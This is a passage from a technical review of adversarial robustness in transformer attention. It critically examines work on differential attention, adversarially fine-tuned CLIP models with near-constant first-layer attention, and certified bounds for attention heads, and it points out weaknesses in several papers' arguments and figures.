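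The sensitivity figures suggest that ART may work by making attention matter less. In a Vision Transformer's first layer, the sum of the bounds fell from 5,382 to 0.025. If these were strict bounds, changing every number in the layer's input by 1 would change the outputs by at most 0.025 in total. A layer that responds so little can pass on very little information about the image, unless a later normalisation step magnifies tiny differences. However, the figures may be approximations. The ART results support the idea that lower sensitivity improves robustness, but they don't show whether lower skew would too.

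### Differential attention: sharper focus, higher sensitivity

Differential attention makes attention sharper on purpose, so it tests the idea from the other direction. A head computes two attention tables from separate queries and keys, then uses the difference

A₁ − λA₂

with λ starting at 0.8. The purpose is to cancel weight that both tables give to irrelevant tokens. Suppose A₁ gives four words 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and A₂ gives each word 0.25. Subtracting 0.8 × 0.25 leaves 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. Two fairly even rows have produced a row that attends to a single word. The new row sums to 1 − λ, and in other cases some of its entries are negative, so the usual entropy formula no longer applies.

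Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, show how subtraction can amplify an attack. If ∇A₁ and ∇A₂ describe how each table responds to a change in the input, then

‖∇(A₁ − λA₂)‖² = ‖∇A₁‖² + λ²‖∇A₂‖² − 2λ ‖∇A₁‖ ‖∇A₂‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. When they point the same way, a change in the input moves both tables alike and the subtraction removes most of it. When they point in opposite directions, the same change raises a token's weight in A₁ and lowers it in A₂, and the difference moves by both amounts. With λ at 0.8 and both gradients of length 1, the combined length is 0.2 for gradients that agree, 1.28 for gradients at right angles and 1.8 for opposed ones. The attention on the clean input can be identical in all three cases, so the same degree of skew is compatible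 with a ninefold difference in sensitivity.

Takahashi and colleagues argue that training favours opposed gradients because subtraction sharpens the focus only if the two tables respond differently to the same region. This argument is plausible but not a proof, since cancelling noise that both tables share would seem to need gradients that agree. In their measurements, opposed gradients dominated in single-layer models and also appeared throughout DiffCLIP, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP with differential attention. Gradients can do harm without being fully opposed. If ordinary attention also had a gradient of length 1, differential attention would be more sensitive whenever the angle between its two gradients exceeded about 66 degrees.

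To test this, they trained small Vision Transformers with each kind of attention on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Among the one-layer models, both patches and faint changes to the whole image fooled the differential version more often. The table shows how often PGD fooled it on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 1/255.

| Starting value of λ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
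| Attack success rate | 40.7% | 67.7% | 85.0% | 75.3% | 49.6% | 41.6% |

The rise up to 0.8 fits the formula. But if the gradients stay opposed and keep the same lengths, a larger λ should keep increasing the sensitivity, so the fall after 0.8 doesn't fit. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that too much cancellation reduces the effect. Whatever the reason, the strength of the subtraction alone doesn't predict how easy the model is to fool.

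The result also depends on depth. The comparison covered models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers. On CIFAR-10, attacks limited to 1/255 succeeded less often as the differential model became deeper, and eventually less often than against ordinary attention. At 4/255, both kinds of model were easy to fool at every depth. Four-layer models on Tiny ImageNet did not show the same reversal. Attacks at 1/255 succeeded 28.2% of the time against differential attention and 23.1% against ordinary attention. For patches 8 pixels wide, the rates were 64.7% and 61.4%.

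The theory offered for the reversal does not explain it. Suppose each differential layer multiplies a disturbance by at most αL₁, where α is the reduction from noise cancellation, and each ordinary layer multiplies it by at most L₂. After D layers, the limits are (αL₁)^D and L₂^D. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that these limits cross at some depth, but whichever factor is larger in one layer also has the larger power at every depth, so the limits can't cross. The cause must be something else, such as cancellation that works better in later layers.

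Deeper models also had higher local Lipschitz estimates, averaged over their attention layers, even where they were harder to fool. The estimates came from random noise, which may miss the direction an attacker would choose. Still, the result suggests that the sensitivity of attention layers is not enough to judge a classifier's robustness, because later steps can cancel a disturbance and the label changes only if enough of it reaches the output.

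### Robust models with almost constant first-layer attention

The clearest evidence against treating skew as a defect comes from models that adversarial training has made robust. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, studied versions of CLIP whose developers had fine-tuned them on attacked images. Starting at the input, they copied parts of one of these versions, FARE, into standard CLIP and attacked each hybrid with AutoAttack, a widely used test suite. The changes were at most 4/255 per pixel. These are the results on the photo collection Caltech256:

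| Parts copied from FARE | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| The step that turns patches into vectors | 55.0% |
| That step and the first attention layer | 80.7% |

Copying further layers added little. The first copied part runs before the model computes any attention, and it accounts for about two thirds of the final accuracy. FARE's version of this part weakens fine detail, where small attacks tend to make their changes, and strengthens broad shapes.

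The first attention layer had also changed. In standard CLIP, the CLS token's attention follows the outlines and textures of objects. In FARE, it concentrates heavily on white regions, often in the background. Nie and colleagues compared the layer's output for a plain white image with its outputs for 500 random images. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 in FARE and 0.37 in standard CLIP. Output similarity doesn't measure how concentrated the attention is, because a layer could also produce nearly constant outputs by spreading its attention evenly or by giving all patches similar values. But the attention maps show that a robust model can strongly prefer certain patches, which is one of the two kinds of skew that might have seemed to signal weakness.

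They suggest that white regions are a stable place to attend to because small changes make little relative difference to very bright pixels. To test whether a stable first layer helps, they left CLIP's parameters unchanged and replaced the output h of its first attention layer with

αF + βh

where F is a fixed table of numbers that is the same for every image. In the simplest version, F is the layer's own output for a white image, α is 1.2 and β is 0. The first attention layer then passes on the same numbers whatever the image shows. They combined this with a slight blur of the input. The table gives accuracy in percent, with AutoAttack again limited to 4/255. EuroSAT is a set of satellite images.

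| Change to CLIP | Caltech256, clean | Caltech256, attacked | EuroSAT, clean | EuroSAT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 0.0 | 54.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed attention output | 88.3 | 44.2 | 42.2 | 1.8 |
| Blur | 87.3 | 57.5 | 52.0 | 16.8 |
| Both | 86.9 | 82.5 | 46.2 | 36.7 |

This intervention does change attention, and on Caltech256 it improves robustness a lot with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On satellite images, holding the output constant does little by itself and removes information that the classifier needs. In both cases, the benefit comes from preventing the first attention layer from responding to the image, not from making attention more even.

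The accuracies under attack are probably too high. Averaged over 16 datasets, the simplest version kept 48.4% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 39.2% under ordinary PGD with the same limit on perturbation size, so its true robust accuracy can't be above 39.2%. Under another attack, C&W, doubling the limit from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered accuracy only from 54.0% to 53.9%, so C&W may be failing to find the most damaging perturbations.

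All of these attacks make faint changes to the whole image. An attacker who uses a sticker instead could exploit FARE's preference for white regions by adding a white region anywhere in the image.

Gao and colleagues measured attention entropy in Vision Transformers after what they call adversarial fine-tuning, which used ordinary blur and noise rather than attacks. Tuning on blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, but tuning on either corruption made almost no difference to accuracy on the other. With so little transfer between two simple corruptions, there's no reason to assume that the tuned models would resist an attack.

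Their entropy results don't settle the direction of the effect either. The gap in entropy between a clean image and its blurred copy was largest in the untuned model, so tuning seems to have made attention steadier under blur. But Gao and colleagues first interpret a positive gap as more spread-out attention on the altered image, then interpret the untuned model's larger gap as more concentrated attention. Under noise, the untuned model differed from the tuned ones mainly in layers 2 to 5, and the difference shrank in later layers. The tuned models became more accurate on noisy images without a large, lasting change in how they spread their attention.

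### What a certified bound can settle

An attack may fail only because it was too weak. A certificate avoids this problem by giving a bound that holds for every permitted input. The simplest kind divides the correct label's lead in score over its nearest rival by the most that lead can shrink per unit of change in the input. If the lead is 2 and can shrink by at most 10 per unit, no change smaller than 0.2 can flip the label.

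Bouri and colleagues report that 93.8% of ART's IMDB predictions are certified against changes of size 1 in the word vectors. Their proof limits only how far the winning label's score can fall, but a rival's score may rise at the same time, so the proof needs to limit the change in the gap between them. If the scores are 2 and 1, a fall of 0.6 and a rise of 0.6 change them to 1.4 and 1.6, which flips the label even though the winning score fell by less than the original gap of 1. The paper also approximates the sensitivity when calculating the certified sizes, so the figures are better read as estimates than as guarantees.

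A valid bound can be too loose to be useful. If 12 layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 2, multiplying the constants gives a bound of 4,096, even if the layers cancel most disturbances. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) points out that a weak certificate doesn't show whether the model is fragile or the bound is loose, and therefore asks how accurately the worst case can be calculated for a single attention head.

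It is sometimes easy to compute exactly whether any allowed substitution can flip the label. In the first layer of a BERT classifier, CLS has the same query in every text, so each candidate word at a given position has a fixed score s. In the four-word example, it also has a fixed value h. The output is Σ eˢh / Σ eˢ. The denominator is always positive, so the output is negative only when the numerator is. Each word adds its own term to the numerator, so the lowest possible numerator is the sum of the lowest terms at each position. Suppose an attacker may replace "funny" with "odd" (score 0, value −0.5), "tender" with "soft" (1, 0.2) and "gripping" with "tense" (3, 0.3). The lowest terms, in the order of the review, are −0.5, 0.54, 1 and 6.03. Their sum is 7.07, so none of the eight possible reviews flips the label.

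For a 100-word text with ten candidates at each position, this method checks 1,000 candidates instead of 10¹⁰⁰ texts. To find the lowest possible output, not just its sign, Ataei repeats the calculation with thresholds other than zero. If the query can also vary and the words' vectors can take any value within a range, deciding whether the output can pass a given threshold is NP-hard even with two tokens, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

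The softmax isn't what makes it hard. If an attacker changes the scores from s to s′ and the weights from a to a′, Ataei proves that

Σ_j |a_j − a′_j| ≤ ½ (max_j (s′_j − s_j) − min_j (s′_j − s_j))

Lowering the score of "gripping" from 3 to 2, for example, can move at most 0.25 of the attention, and it actually moves 0.20. The limit depends on how far the attacker can move the scores, not on the number of tokens or the skew of the original weights. How far the scores can move depends on the query and key matrices and on the permitted changes.

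Ataei calculates a measure of concentration for each head, 1 − Σ a_j², which is 0.33 for the four-word review and would be 0.75 for equal weights. He uses it only as a description, not in any of his bounds. On every head of GPT-2, his more accurate certificate was tighter than two standard methods that bound one operation at a time, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The certificate covers one head with its other inputs under control, so it can't yet certify the label of a classifier with many layers.

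Extreme concentration makes the worst case easier to calculate. Suppose a head reads 128 tokens, and one token's score stays at least 10 above all the others for every permitted input. That token then always keeps more than 99% of the attention, so even a simple certificate is almost exact. The worst case can still be large if the attacker can change the dominant token's value.
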